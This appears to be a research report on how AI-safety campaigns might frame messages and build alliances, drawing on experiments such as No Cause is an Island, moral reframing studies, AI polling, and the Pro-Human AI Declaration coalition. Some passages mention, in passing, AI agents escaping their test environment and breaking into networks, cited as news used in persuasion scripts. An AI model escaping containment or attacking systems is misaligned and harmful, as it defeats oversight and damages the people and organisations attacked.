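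Maio and colleagues mention earlier work in which a similar procedure, confronting people with a gap between their values and their view of themselves, changed values for more than six months. But those were the values the researchers had targeted. The Cardiff students ranked the other values within the same session, so nobody knows how long the spillover to those values lasted. *The dual route to value change* lists priming as one of five things that can help values change, along with adaptation, identification, the wish to be consistent and direct persuasion, but describes the evidence on value change as scarce.

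If the effect is real but fades within an hour, an environmental charity's leaflet would not help an AI-safety group that knocks on the same door a month later. The charity's message could still help if the two organisations shared a stall or an email, so that people saw a petition on AI immediately after reading about woodland. Organisations would benefit from using similar language over many years only if the effect lasted.

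### What people think their neighbours care about

The Common Cause Foundation also argues that people underestimate how much others hold compassionate values. Its *Values mapping* describes a survey in which the Foundation asked 1,000 adults across Britain what they valued and what they thought their fellow citizens valued. *Perceptions Matter* (2016) reports the results. The Foundation considers people's perceptions of others' values critical to whether they take part in civic life.

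People might be more willing to take part in a cause if they learned that others share their values. A woman who thinks her neighbours care only about money will expect nobody to come to a public meeting, so she stays at home. If she learned that most of them care about the same things she does, she might go. This wouldn't require anyone's values to change, so it avoids most of the difficulties with the four steps. The Cardiff students' rankings also suggest that people respond to what they believe their peers value, even when researchers have made up the information about those peers.

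But a gap between how people describe themselves and how they describe others doesn't prove that they misjudge others. People tend to rate themselves above the average person, a habit that Maio and colleagues measured in another experiment. If everyone exaggerates their own compassion a little, the survey will show a gap even when people judge their neighbours correctly. The link with civic life could also run the other way, because people who often go to public meetings will meet many public-spirited people.

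An experiment could test this by telling a random half of a town's residents how the town answered the questions about values, then counting how many people from each half come to the next meeting. An AI-safety group could run a simpler version, which need not mention values, by telling people how many of their neighbours want AI companies to meet safety standards.

### What 652 people said they would do

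*No Cause is an Island* is the most direct test of spillover between causes. It drew on a British panel of 13,820 people who regularly answered surveys by email. The researchers randomly assigned panel members to read one of six short texts about either WWF, a conservation charity, or Scope, a disability charity, and 652 people responded.

| Version | Text about WWF | Text about Scope |
|---|---|---|
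| Care | People's love of nature and their feelings about woodland | Prejudice and unequal treatment, and disabled people's right to live as they choose |
| Money | Woodland's contribution of around £1.2 billion to the British economy | Savings for disabled people and the state from early help that costs £500 per family |
| Mixed | Both | Both |

The researchers adapted the texts from the charities' material, and communications staff at both charities checked that the texts sounded authentic. This makes them much more realistic than a list of words to memorise.

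Next, participants answered one of two kinds of questionnaire. One asked how far they agreed with 25 statements about the environment, disability, child poverty and other public issues. The other asked whether they intended to help an organisation working on the environment or on disability. Some people answered about the cause they had just read about, and others about the other cause.

| Outcome | For the cause in the text | For the other cause |
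|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | No significant difference between versions | No significant difference |
| Intention to donate | No significant difference, though the care texts did slightly better | No significant difference |
| Intention to write to an MP, volunteer or join a meeting | Care texts did better than money or mixed texts | Care texts did better than money or mixed texts |

People who had read about the love of woodland were more willing to volunteer for a disability charity than people who had read about its economic value, and this is the result that campaigners quote.

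The other two rows matter as much, because the care texts made people readier to go to a meeting without any detectable rise in their concern about disabled people or wildlife. This is hard to explain if the texts worked by making people more compassionate, since one would then expect them to express more concern. Crompton and colleagues suggest that people answer questions about attitudes by consulting views they already hold, whereas intentions shift more easily. They also acknowledge that their groups may have been too small to reveal a change in attitudes.

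They explain the result on donations by suggesting that it takes more to get people to promise money, because a person filling in an online survey could give it at once, while volunteering or joining a meeting may seem distant. That is plausible, but it would mean that the texts affected only promises that people would not have to keep soon.

Tom Crompton, who led the study, and Oliver Smith set up the Common Cause Foundation as an independent organisation in 2015 with a grant from WWF-UK. The study therefore comes from people who had advocated its conclusion for years. To their credit, they reported the results that disappointed them and printed all six texts, so anyone can check what the participants read.

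### Better than what?

None of the participants read a neutral text, so the study can't show whether the care texts helped or the money texts did harm.

Suppose people rate their willingness to help a disability charity from 1 to 7, and those who have read nothing relevant average 4.0. The care text about woodland might raise the average to 4.4 while the money text leaves it at 4.0, or the care text might leave it at 4.0 while the money text lowers it to 3.6. The difference is 0.4 points either way, but the conservation charity's appeal helps the disability charity only in the first case. In the second, the most the appeal can do is avoid talking about money, and a text on any unrelated subject would work equally well.

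Earlier experiments provide evidence for both cases. In the Cardiff experiment, benevolence words increased helping compared with the names of foods, which favours the first case. Crompton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vohs and colleagues in which reminders of money reduced donations compared with a neutral topic, which favours the second. Both experiments relied on priming, so neither is conclusive.

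The texts also differed in more than the values they appealed to. Scope's care text describes people who face prejudice and live alone, while its money text describes an efficient programme with a great return on investment. A reader of the money text might well conclude that Scope is doing fine and has less need of volunteers. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who read the money text about one charity were also less willing to help the other, and Scope being well run is no reason to refuse to help WWF. But the talk of costs and assets may have bored or irritated people, making them less inclined to volunteer for anything.

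The mixed texts did no better than the money texts, and Crompton and colleagues conclude that charities should avoid appeals to money, even alongside appeals to care. If AI-safety groups followed this rule strictly, they might have to stop talking about lost wages and rising electricity bills. They would be giving up a lot on the strength of this evidence, since messages about jobs have done well in other tests. Telling a worker that she may lose her income is also quite different from telling her that woodland contributes £1.2 billion to the economy.

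### An effect the study could hardly have missed, and many it could

Crompton and colleagues don't report how many people answered in each group. Six texts and three questionnaires (one on attitudes and two on intentions) make 18 groups, so if the 652 people were spread evenly, there were about 36 in each. The researchers assigned 82 people who had completed the earlier values questionnaire to each group, or 1,476 in total, so most of them can't have responded.

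The size of the groups determines how small an effect a study can detect. For a comparison of two groups with n people in each, a common rule is:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

With 100 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √0.02, or about 0.40 standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.40 standard deviations would raise the share of people willing to join a meeting from 25% to about 39%, which is a large change to expect from reading a few short paragraphs.

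The actual groups were probably smaller. Combining the two care texts and the two money texts gives about 72 people per group for each outcome, which makes the smallest detectable effect 0.47 standard deviations. The researchers would probably have missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in attitudes or donations, so the null results don't show that values have no influence on either.

Small groups also make the positive result less reliable. With 72 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.33 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.15, the study could have detected it only if chance more than doubled the estimate, and the published result would then overstate the effect.

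There is another sign that the effect may be exaggerated, or that it doesn't work through values. Crompton and colleagues found that people with higher priority scores, who put concern for others further ahead of their own status and success, were more willing to write, volunteer or attend. A priority score one standard deviation higher went with 0.20 standard deviations more willingness. To raise willingness by 0.33 standard deviations in this way, a text would have to shift its reader's values by more than one and a half standard deviations, which is more than any leaflet does. The comparison is rough because a questionnaire measures values imperfectly, and bringing a value to mind may work differently from holding it more strongly. Even so, something simpler, such as the tone of the texts, may explain part of the effect.

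### "No significant difference" and "equally effective"

The boldest claim in *No Cause is an Island* is that the care texts were as effective for the other cause as for the one they described. If so, an appeal to shared values in a text about conservation would be as effective at building support for disability causes as for conservation itself.

The researchers tested whether the advantage of the care texts depended on which cause people answered about. They found no significant difference between causes, whether they compared the care texts with the money texts (p = 0.52) or with the mixed texts (p = 0.16). A p-value of 0.52 means that if the advantage were the same for both causes, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about half the time. The test was weak, so it could have missed a real difference.

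Comparing two effects is harder than detecting one because it involves four groups of people, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. With 72 people per group, the smallest detectable gap between the two effects is 2.8 × √(4 ÷ 72), or about 0.66 standard deviations. If the care texts had raised willingness by 0.6 standard deviations for their own cause and by 0.2 for the other, the second effect would have been two-thirds smaller, but the researchers would most likely have reported no significant difference.

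The better evidence for spillover is that support for the other cause, taken by itself, was significantly higher after the care texts than after the other texts. This suggests something carried over, but it doesn't show how much, or whether it was goodwill from the care texts or irritation from the others.

A small spillover could still be valuable because large charities reach so many people. For example, an AI-safety group might email 1,000 people and get 20 extra letters to MPs. If an environmental charity emailed 100,000 people and its appeal was only a tenth as effective at producing letters about AI, it would get two extra letters per 1,000 people, or 200 in total. But detecting an effect this small would take a much larger study than *No Cause is an Island*. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,570 people in each group, which is more than twice that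 paper's entire sample.

### Would it reach AI?

None of these experiments included AI, and conservation and disability may be easy to connect through shared values. Both are obviously charitable causes, so a reader in a generous mood will readily see helping either one as generous. The same reader could see rules for AI companies as a technical or national security issue.

Crompton and colleagues found that people with high priority scores worried more than others about the environment, disability, child poverty and cuts to the welfare state. But they were neither more nor less likely to worry about national security or economic growth. People who valued universalism highly were less likely to worry about threats to national security.

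AI could fall on either side of this line. A campaign about chatbots that harm children resembles causes that compassionate people already support. A campaign about AI agents that break into company networks is closer to national security, and an appeal to universalism might add little support for it, or even attract people inclined to discount such threats. The break-ins of July 2026 gave campaigners a vivid example for the second kind of campaign, so the message that best fits the news may gain the least from an environmental charity's leaflets.

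*Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence* (Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines the opposition between care and money among people who build AI. It surveyed 185 developers of medical AI about fairness, transparency and profit. (Weinstein also worked on *No Cause is an Island*.) Developers who held a value more strongly, or heard messages about it more often, had stronger intentions to act on it, while those who felt a conflict between values had weaker intentions. This fits the idea that the pursuit of profit can get in the way of concern for others. But a survey can't show that the messages changed anyone's intentions, and a developer's willingness to admit flaws in a product is very different from a voter's support for a law.

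### Do supporters of other causes worry about AI?

The first wave of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey asked 4,890 US adults about charitable causes between July and September 2024. Some rated the importance of ten causes, and the rest rated their support for donations to them. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both questions. AI risk was in the bottom half for importance, although even the low-ranking causes scored closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important".

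In Rethink Priorities' data, Democrats rated the importance of climate change at 8.7 out of 10 on average and Republicans at 5.8, but the parties hardly differed on AI risk. If concern about AI came from the same values as concern about the climate, one would expect it to show at least some of the same divide. The absence of a divide is mild evidence that the two causes draw on different motives. That helps anyone seeking votes from both parties, but it gives less reason to expect climate supporters to be natural allies. The evidence is only mild because averages can hide a link. Within each party, the people who worry most about the climate might also worry most about AI. The data would allow a direct check, since everyone rated all ten causes.

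The report's correlations are between different views of AI. People who agreed that AI could seriously endanger humanity also tended to agree that ethical problems such as biased algorithms should take priority over speculative dangers (a correlation of 0.49). The first statement stresses a danger that the second treats as less urgent, but many people seem to have understood both as "AI can do harm" and agreed. A habit of agreeing with everything doesn't explain this very well, because people who agreed with either statement tended to disagree that companies should develop AI as fast as possible (−0.34 and −0.18).

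In the second wave, which surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities showed some people a version of the ethics statement without the comparison to speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, agreement averaged 1.4 for this version and 1.0 for the original. People are apparently more willing to express concern about bias when they don't also have to dismiss catastrophic risks. This should encourage AI-ethics and AI-safety groups to work together, at least as far as public opinion goes. But concern about AI was mild in this wave, with 37% worrying "only a little bit" and 19% not at all.

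Even a strong correlation between supporting other causes and worrying about AI would not be evidence of spillover, because concern for strangers could lead people to do both. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people care a great deal about strangers. Of these, 300 support a climate charity and 300 support AI rules. Of the other 500, 100 support each. If nothing else connects the two causes, half of the charity's 400 supporters will also support AI rules, compared with a third of everyone else.

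Now the charity runs a campaign and gains 100 supporters, but the number of people who support AI rules stays at 400. Support for the two causes was correlated before the campaign because the same kind of person likes both. Spillover would mean that a message about the climate raised the 400 to 410 or 450, and only a randomised experiment could show that.

An AI-safety group could still use the correlation to find people who already agree with it. If the group wrote to the charity's original supporters, 50 in every 100 would already favour AI rules, compared with 40 in every 100 members of the public.

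## Should a campaign use one appeal for everyone or a different one for each audience?

An AI-safety group that writes to a climate charity's supporters can assume most of them care about strangers. It knows less about members of a business club or a conservative church, and campaigners disagree about whether to send them the same letter.

Supporters of Common Cause would send everyone the same message, one that appeals to care for others and for nature. Values matching instead fits a message to the values its audience already ranks highest. Its best-known advocate, the British environmental campaigner Chris Rose, explains in *What Makes People Tick* a commercial model called Value Modes, which sorts people by values instead of by age, sex or class. Settlers look for safety, security and belonging. Prospectors want the esteem of others, and then self-esteem. Pioneers have largely met those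 needs, and most are progressives, according to Rose (2025). IPPR's *How One Nation Labour can bridge the values divide* applies the same groups to British politics. Its map has one axis from social conservatism to social liberalism and another from personal success to community, much like the two oppositions in Schwartz's circle.

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the moral concerns of people who would usually oppose it. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) builds on surveys in which American liberals cared more than conservatives about fairness and preventing harm, while conservatives cared more about loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity.

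Here is how each strategy might argue for a bill that requires independent tests of the most powerful AI models before release:

| Strategy | Reader | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Common Cause | Everyone | We look out for one another, including people we will never meet. Nobody should come to harm because a company skipped a safety test. |
| Values matching | Settlers | You check who is at the door before you open it. Let's check powerful AI before it reaches our families. |
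| Values matching | Prospectors | The best companies can prove they are the best. Tough tests will make our AI the one the world wants to buy. |
| Values matching | Pioneers | AI will affect people who have no say in how companies build it. Independent tests would protect them too. |
| Moral reframing | Conservatives who dislike regulation | No company is above the laws of this nation. If AI firms want to do business here, they should first show that they won't endanger Americans. |

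The message for Pioneers is nearly the same as the one for everyone. The see-saw theory gives little reason to object to the messages for Settlers and conservatives, which appeal to security, order and loyalty. The main disagreement is over the message for Prospectors, because it appeals to status and success.

### Do people who value success respond better to talk of money?

If appeals work better when they match the reader's values, the texts about money in *No Cause is an Island* should have done relatively well with readers who cared more about status and success. Crompton and colleagues had measured participants' values three months earlier, so they could test this. They found no sign of it and concluded that the care texts worked better whatever the reader's values.

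The test was an interaction, which measures how much the advantage of one text over another changes with the reader's priority score. Comparing the care and money texts, the researchers found a coefficient of 0.09 with a p-value of 0.33. (For the care and mixed texts, it was 0.03, with a p-value of 0.78.) A p-value of 0.33 means the estimate was about 0.97 standard errors from zero, which gives the margin of error:

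standard error ≈ 0.09 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.09

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.09 ± 0.18, or −0.09 to +0.27

Suppose the care text had an average advantage of 0.30 standard deviations, and the coefficient shows how much that advantage changes with each standard deviation of priority score. (The exact scaling depends on how the researchers coded the texts.) If the coefficient were at the top of its interval, the advantage would be 0.57 for readers one standard deviation above the average score and 0.03 for readers one standard deviation below it. For readers two standard deviations below, the money text would do better. By the rule of thumb of 2.8 standard errors, the study had a good chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about 0.26 or larger. The study therefore can't rule out the pattern Rose would predict.

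It was also a weak test of what he would write. A text about what woodland is worth to the economy doesn't offer a Prospector any esteem or success of her own. None of the texts was written for Settlers either, though their concern for safety is the one most relevant to AI.

The evidence for Value Modes is no better. Crompton and colleagues complain that its proponents, citing commercial sensitivity, have not opened their data to other researchers. Until they do, a campaign that buys the model has to trust that it is accurate.

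### Selling Obamacare to conservatives

There is more public evidence for moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance to win $50 if it worked. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, while 34% contradicted those values, for example by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law. Of 84 conservatives asked to persuade liberals to support English as the official language, 8% appealed to values that liberals hold more strongly. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that moral reframing "is not intuitive to people."

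The next four experiments tested whether reframed arguments work. Participants read a short article and then rated their agreement with a policy on a five-point scale.

| Policy | Target audience | Reframed argument | Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Conservatives | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness argument | +0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Loyalty and authority argument | +0.52 |
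| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | +0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty, as above | Article on skiing | +0.52 |
| English as the official language | Liberals | Fairness: it helps immigrants avoid discrimination | Article on neckties | +0.42 |

Half a point on a five-point scale is a large effect for one article. This evidence is also better than that of *No Cause is an Island*, because the comparison with neutral articles on skiing and neckties shows that the reframed arguments gained support and didn't just avoid losing it.

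But each experiment had only about 260 to 310 participants, and several results were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The gain from the loyalty argument over the skiing article could have been anywhere from 0.02 to 1.02 points. On universal health care in general, as opposed to Obamacare, the purity argument had an advantage of 0.26 points, which was not quite significant.

The "conservatives" were also rather moderate. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effects for people one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). In the health-care experiment, that was 4.72 (an average of 3.21 plus a standard deviation of 1.51), less than one point to the right of "moderate". The results are weak evidence of how a committed conservative would respond.

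In a later review, Feinberg and Willer (2019) concluded that research suggests moral framing is effective. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) studied whether appeals to conservative values could win conservatives over to environmental protection. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated that work with a plan registered in advance. In both of its studies, the appeals failed to bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intentions. This doesn't refute the experiments on marriage or military spending, but half a point now looks optimistic as a forecast for a new issue.

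Part of the difficulty may be that campaigners guess their audience's values wrongly. In three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Fitting the message to each person's own top value modestly raised concern and support for policies. Assuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. The average result of a tailored campaign therefore depends on how often it guesses right:

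average effect = share guessed right × gain − share guessed wrong × loss

If a right guess about someone's values helps as much as a wrong one hurts, a campaign has to guess right more than half the time to do any good. It will usually be wrong to assume that a conservative values loyalty most if most conservatives put care first. Loyalty can still work as an additional argument, since people who put care first may also be patriotic. But these experiments give a better reason for Common Cause's choice of message than its own theory does, because care may suit most audiences by matching what they already value.

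### Where left and right differ on AI

Moral reframing is meant to win over opponents, and AI safety has fewer opponents than Obamacare did. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little.

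Republicans and Democrats differ more when a question involves the role of government or the downsides of regulation. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties share the concern but differ on regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. Most chose the rules, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. A campaign may need a special argument to convince Republicans that the government should act, but probably not to convince them that AI is dangerous.

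In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters real quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI should develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. Forty-four per cent agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against the working man and undermines America. Fewer agreed with praise for AI from Sam Altman of OpenAI (38%), David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser (35%), and the investor Marc Andreessen (32%).

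The Pope's words are close to a Common Cause appeal, and they beat Hawley's populist appeal by 16 points. However, the Pope asked only for moral discernment, which voters can support without giving anything up, while Hawley made a harsh claim that many people who favour regulation would find exaggerated. To compare the values behind the two appeals, researchers would have to pair each with the same demand.

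### One script for four groups

Engagious, an American research firm, tested a single script on both conservatives and liberals. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on its focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions moment by moment.

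The script that worked with all four groups went through these subjects in order:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment and the attack on Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, and AI itself becoming a threat.
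4. Rules, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch".

In July, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced them with the story of Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard. It reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect. If that is right, using a real event may have made a separate argument for conservatives unnecessary.

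Conservatives and liberals still differed over the rules. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation." They worried more than liberals about China, and some of the men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or the government would enforce them competently. A speaker could address each doubt without changing the rest of the argument.

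These are useful clues, but they don't show that the order of the script matters, because Engagious didn't try another order. Between the rounds, it also added Hugging Face, acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped, as could news that came out between the rounds. Participants in a focus group also hear one another, so one horrified person can influence the others.

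Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the work. If each round had 40 participants, its percentages would have a margin of error of about 15 points, even with random sampling. The participants already supported all six rules in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the August script may have changed their fears more than their policy views.

### Miller at the National Conservatism conference

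Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, made a much more tailored case in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including Trump administration staff. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and argued that the country should fear superintelligence.

Miller began with extinction but said that many people seem unconcerned by it, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of Silicon Valley. Permanent unemployment would end the husband's role as breadwinner and make families dependent on the state. AI companions would replace husbands and wives, and superintelligence would become a "false god". He compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and asked why people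 who want strong borders don't want digital ones. He ended by calling for strict rules and treaties to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

PauseAI makes a similar demand, but Miller argued for it from tradition, loyalty, security and religious purity. He shares those values, so he could appeal to them sincerely, which an AI-safety group from the left could not easily imitate. However, the talk shows only that someone can make this case. Miller judged it fairly successful from the questions he got and conservative media interest, but nobody measured the audience's views before and after. Other speakers at the conference, including Hawley, also warned about AI, so many listeners may have already agreed with Miller.

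### Randomised tests

The largest randomised test of arguments about AI in this report compares optimistic and pessimistic messages rather than messages based on left-wing and right-wing values. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation from an invented politician, while a control group read no statement.

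In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who were already positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement than others did, so a campaign can reach them with the same warning it uses for everyone else, even though they might seem to need a different one.

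Getting people to act was harder. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, nearly 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Even if a tailored message raised stated willingness by several points, it might add few signatures.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Populist videos about AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example promises people who lose work to AI a new job, health care and a secure home, at the expense of corporations and billionaires. The result is good for Democratic candidates, but it doesn't show that such videos raise support for safety tests, and a group that needs Republican votes might regret making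 AI a Democratic issue.

Protecting workers also appeals to many Trump voters. Blue Rose Research also asked whether the government should put help for displaced workers ahead of incentives for technology companies, even if this limits profits. Kamala Harris voters favored helping workers by 67% to 15%, and Trump voters by 50% to 24%. A speaker could therefore talk about protecting workers to both groups and leave out the attack on one party.

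The most direct way to choose between the three strategies would be to test a care appeal, a matched appeal and a reframed appeal for the same AI rule on people of each party. None of these experiments did that, and no such test appears to exist.

### When the wrong people read the letter

Tailored messages reach people they weren't meant for. Miller says that excerpts from his talk in a press report caused a fair amount of controversy on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. A refugee charity considering working with an AI-safety group would have good reason to decline after reading the comparison with immigrants. The purity argument for Obamacare has a similar problem because it wins support for the uninsured by presenting them as unclean.

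There is less evidence that audiences punish a group for using different arguments. Feinberg and Willer found that, among people who recognised that a reframed argument would be more persuasive, 20% of liberals and 6% of conservatives still wouldn't have used it. That may reflect a dislike of insincerity, but it doesn't show how readers would react if they found both versions. In the marriage experiment, liberals who read the loyalty argument were 0.44 points less supportive than liberals who read the fairness argument, though neither group differed significantly from liberals who read about skiing. A reframed message that reaches natural supporters may therefore be more a missed opportunity than a cause of harm.

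Common Cause objects to the Prospector message because of the see-saw effect, for which the evidence so far comes from short experiments. But better data might not settle the dispute. *Reclaiming our 'compass'* (Roderiques, 2025), a blog post by a Common Cause Foundation staff member, presents work on values as liberation rather than a search for better messaging. Someone who thinks society already cares too much about status could reject the Prospector message even if it performed best in every test.

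An AI-safety group can avoid most of these problems by varying its examples and speakers while asking everyone for the same rule. It could tell a church about children and chatbots, and a business club about the attack on Hugging Face, and let each see what it told the other. The group could show other audiences the letters to Settlers and to conservatives in the table, but not Miller's speech, at least if it also wanted the refugee charity's signature.

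## How have AI-safety groups formed alliances with other causes?

A refugee charity's director or board decides whether it signs a letter about AI, however strongly its supporters agree with the letter. In March 2026, the leaders of many organisations signed a declaration on AI. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, as well as a network of Christian leaders, a group of progressive Democrats and Steve Bannon. They may have signed because they shared values, had a common enemy, wanted different things from the same text, or trusted the person who invited them.

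### Three levels of belief

Political scientists have a theory of such alliances, the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began to develop in the 1980s. An advocacy coalition consists of people and organisations who share beliefs and coordinate over time to turn them into policy, while remaining separate. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, divides their beliefs into three levels:

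- **Deep core beliefs** are general convictions about human nature, liberty and equality, whose welfare matters most, and what governments should leave to markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely give them up.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply to a whole field, such as water policy in California. They include views on how serious its problems are, what causes them and who should have authority.
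- **Secondary beliefs** concern details, such as the rules and budget of one programme. They are the easiest to change.

In AI policy, a person's view of how far the state should restrict business is a deep core belief. The view that developers shouldn't be the only ones checking their own models is a policy core belief. A view on whether auditors should report once or twice a year is a secondary belief.

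People's broad beliefs don't always determine their positions on specific policies. Conservatives generally prefer markets, but some support much more government intervention on water pollution than on other issues because they think markets fail in that area. Around Lake Tahoe, people who disagree about whether to develop the land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes that erode badly.

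Sabatier suggests that shared preferences about the main policy choices in a field might be the "stickiest glue" in a coalition. If so, a union and a conservative church could work together for years because both want outside control of AI companies, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

The evidence for this is mixed. IPPA, an international association for public policy research, notes that it is unclear whether coalitions need shared core beliefs or only secondary ones, and that some scholars also stress interests, trust and resources. A systematic review by Wesche (2025) of research on coalitions for sustainability also emphasises trust and access to resources alongside beliefs. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, considers the framework largely descriptive and says most of its hypotheses have little empirical confirmation despite being relatively trivial. The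 framework was also built to explain change over a decade or more, while the alliances on AI are at most a few years old.

### Who should join?

Suppose a campaign wants partners for a bill that requires outside audits of powerful AI models. The framework and its rivals predict different partners.

| What forms the alliance | Who should join | Who should stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared deep values | Groups with a similar outlook on society | Groups from the other side of politics |
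| Shared policy beliefs | Groups of left or right that want outside control of AI companies | Groups that trust the companies to control themselves |
| A shared threat or opponent | Anyone who feels threatened by AI or its makers, including old enemies | Groups that feel safe, or depend on the companies |
| Separate interests | Groups that each gain something from the bill | Sympathetic groups that gain nothing |
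| Brokers and money | Groups that a convener knows, invites or funds | Groups that nobody approached |

Most partners fit several of these theories. Almost all of them would predict that a nurses' union would join if it distrusts AI companies, fears for its members' jobs and knows the convener. We learn more from cases where the theories make different predictions, such as when a group signs a text that omits the demand it cares about most.

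Brokers matter partly because they reduce the number of conversations needed to form an alliance. If 40 organisations negotiated in pairs, they would need 780 conversations (40 × 39 ÷ 2), but a single convener could talk to each of them in 40. The convener also decides whom to talk to, so an alliance can look surprisingly diverse because the convener picked its members for diversity.

### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

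The broadest alliance so far formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published on 4 March. The Future of Life Institute convened the participants and facilitated the drafting, according to NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. (NBC disclosed that its reporter's fellowship came from a centre that has received money from the institute.)

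*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January, not knowing who else was coming until they walked into the room. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them. He had also held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan.

The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders had supported its 2017 principles for AI research. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events through their size and money. Leaving them out must also have made agreement easier, because nobody in the room had to defend them.

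The event's page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), shows that the institute put a lot of work into finding partners. Its staff included a moral theologian who was its liaison to American faith groups, and an organiser responsible for labour outreach and coalition building. Another staff member said religious groups could help build "bipartisan momentum".

The same page credits the institute with writing the preamble, and the published text is identical. The preamble describes the coalition as united by a "simple conviction" that AI should serve humanity. The institute convened the coalition, so its wording is weaker evidence of the partners' motives than anything they wrote themselves.

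Participants did agree to a remarkable degree. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly they converged, and even the least popular position won approval from 94% of attendees. This doesn't mean that 94% accepted the whole document. If 6% of people had rejected each of the 33 principles, and their objections were independent, the share who accepted everything would have been:

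0.94³³ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

If the same 6% had objected every time, 94% of participants would have objected to none of the principles. Most principles had more support than the least popular one, so the actual share is probably well above 13%, but many participants may still have disliked at least one. A draft on the event's page asked signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, which would have made it easier for people with a few objections to sign.

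### Counting the signatures

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, and its website has since listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The number of organisations is a poor guide to the alliance's political weight, because the list in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes a photographer's business and a travel website as well as the teachers' union, and it lists more than a dozen names twice.

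Even the large signatories are easy to misidentify. The institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had signed, but later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity. Another signatory, Common Cause, is an American group that works to strengthen democratic institutions, not the British Common Cause Foundation.

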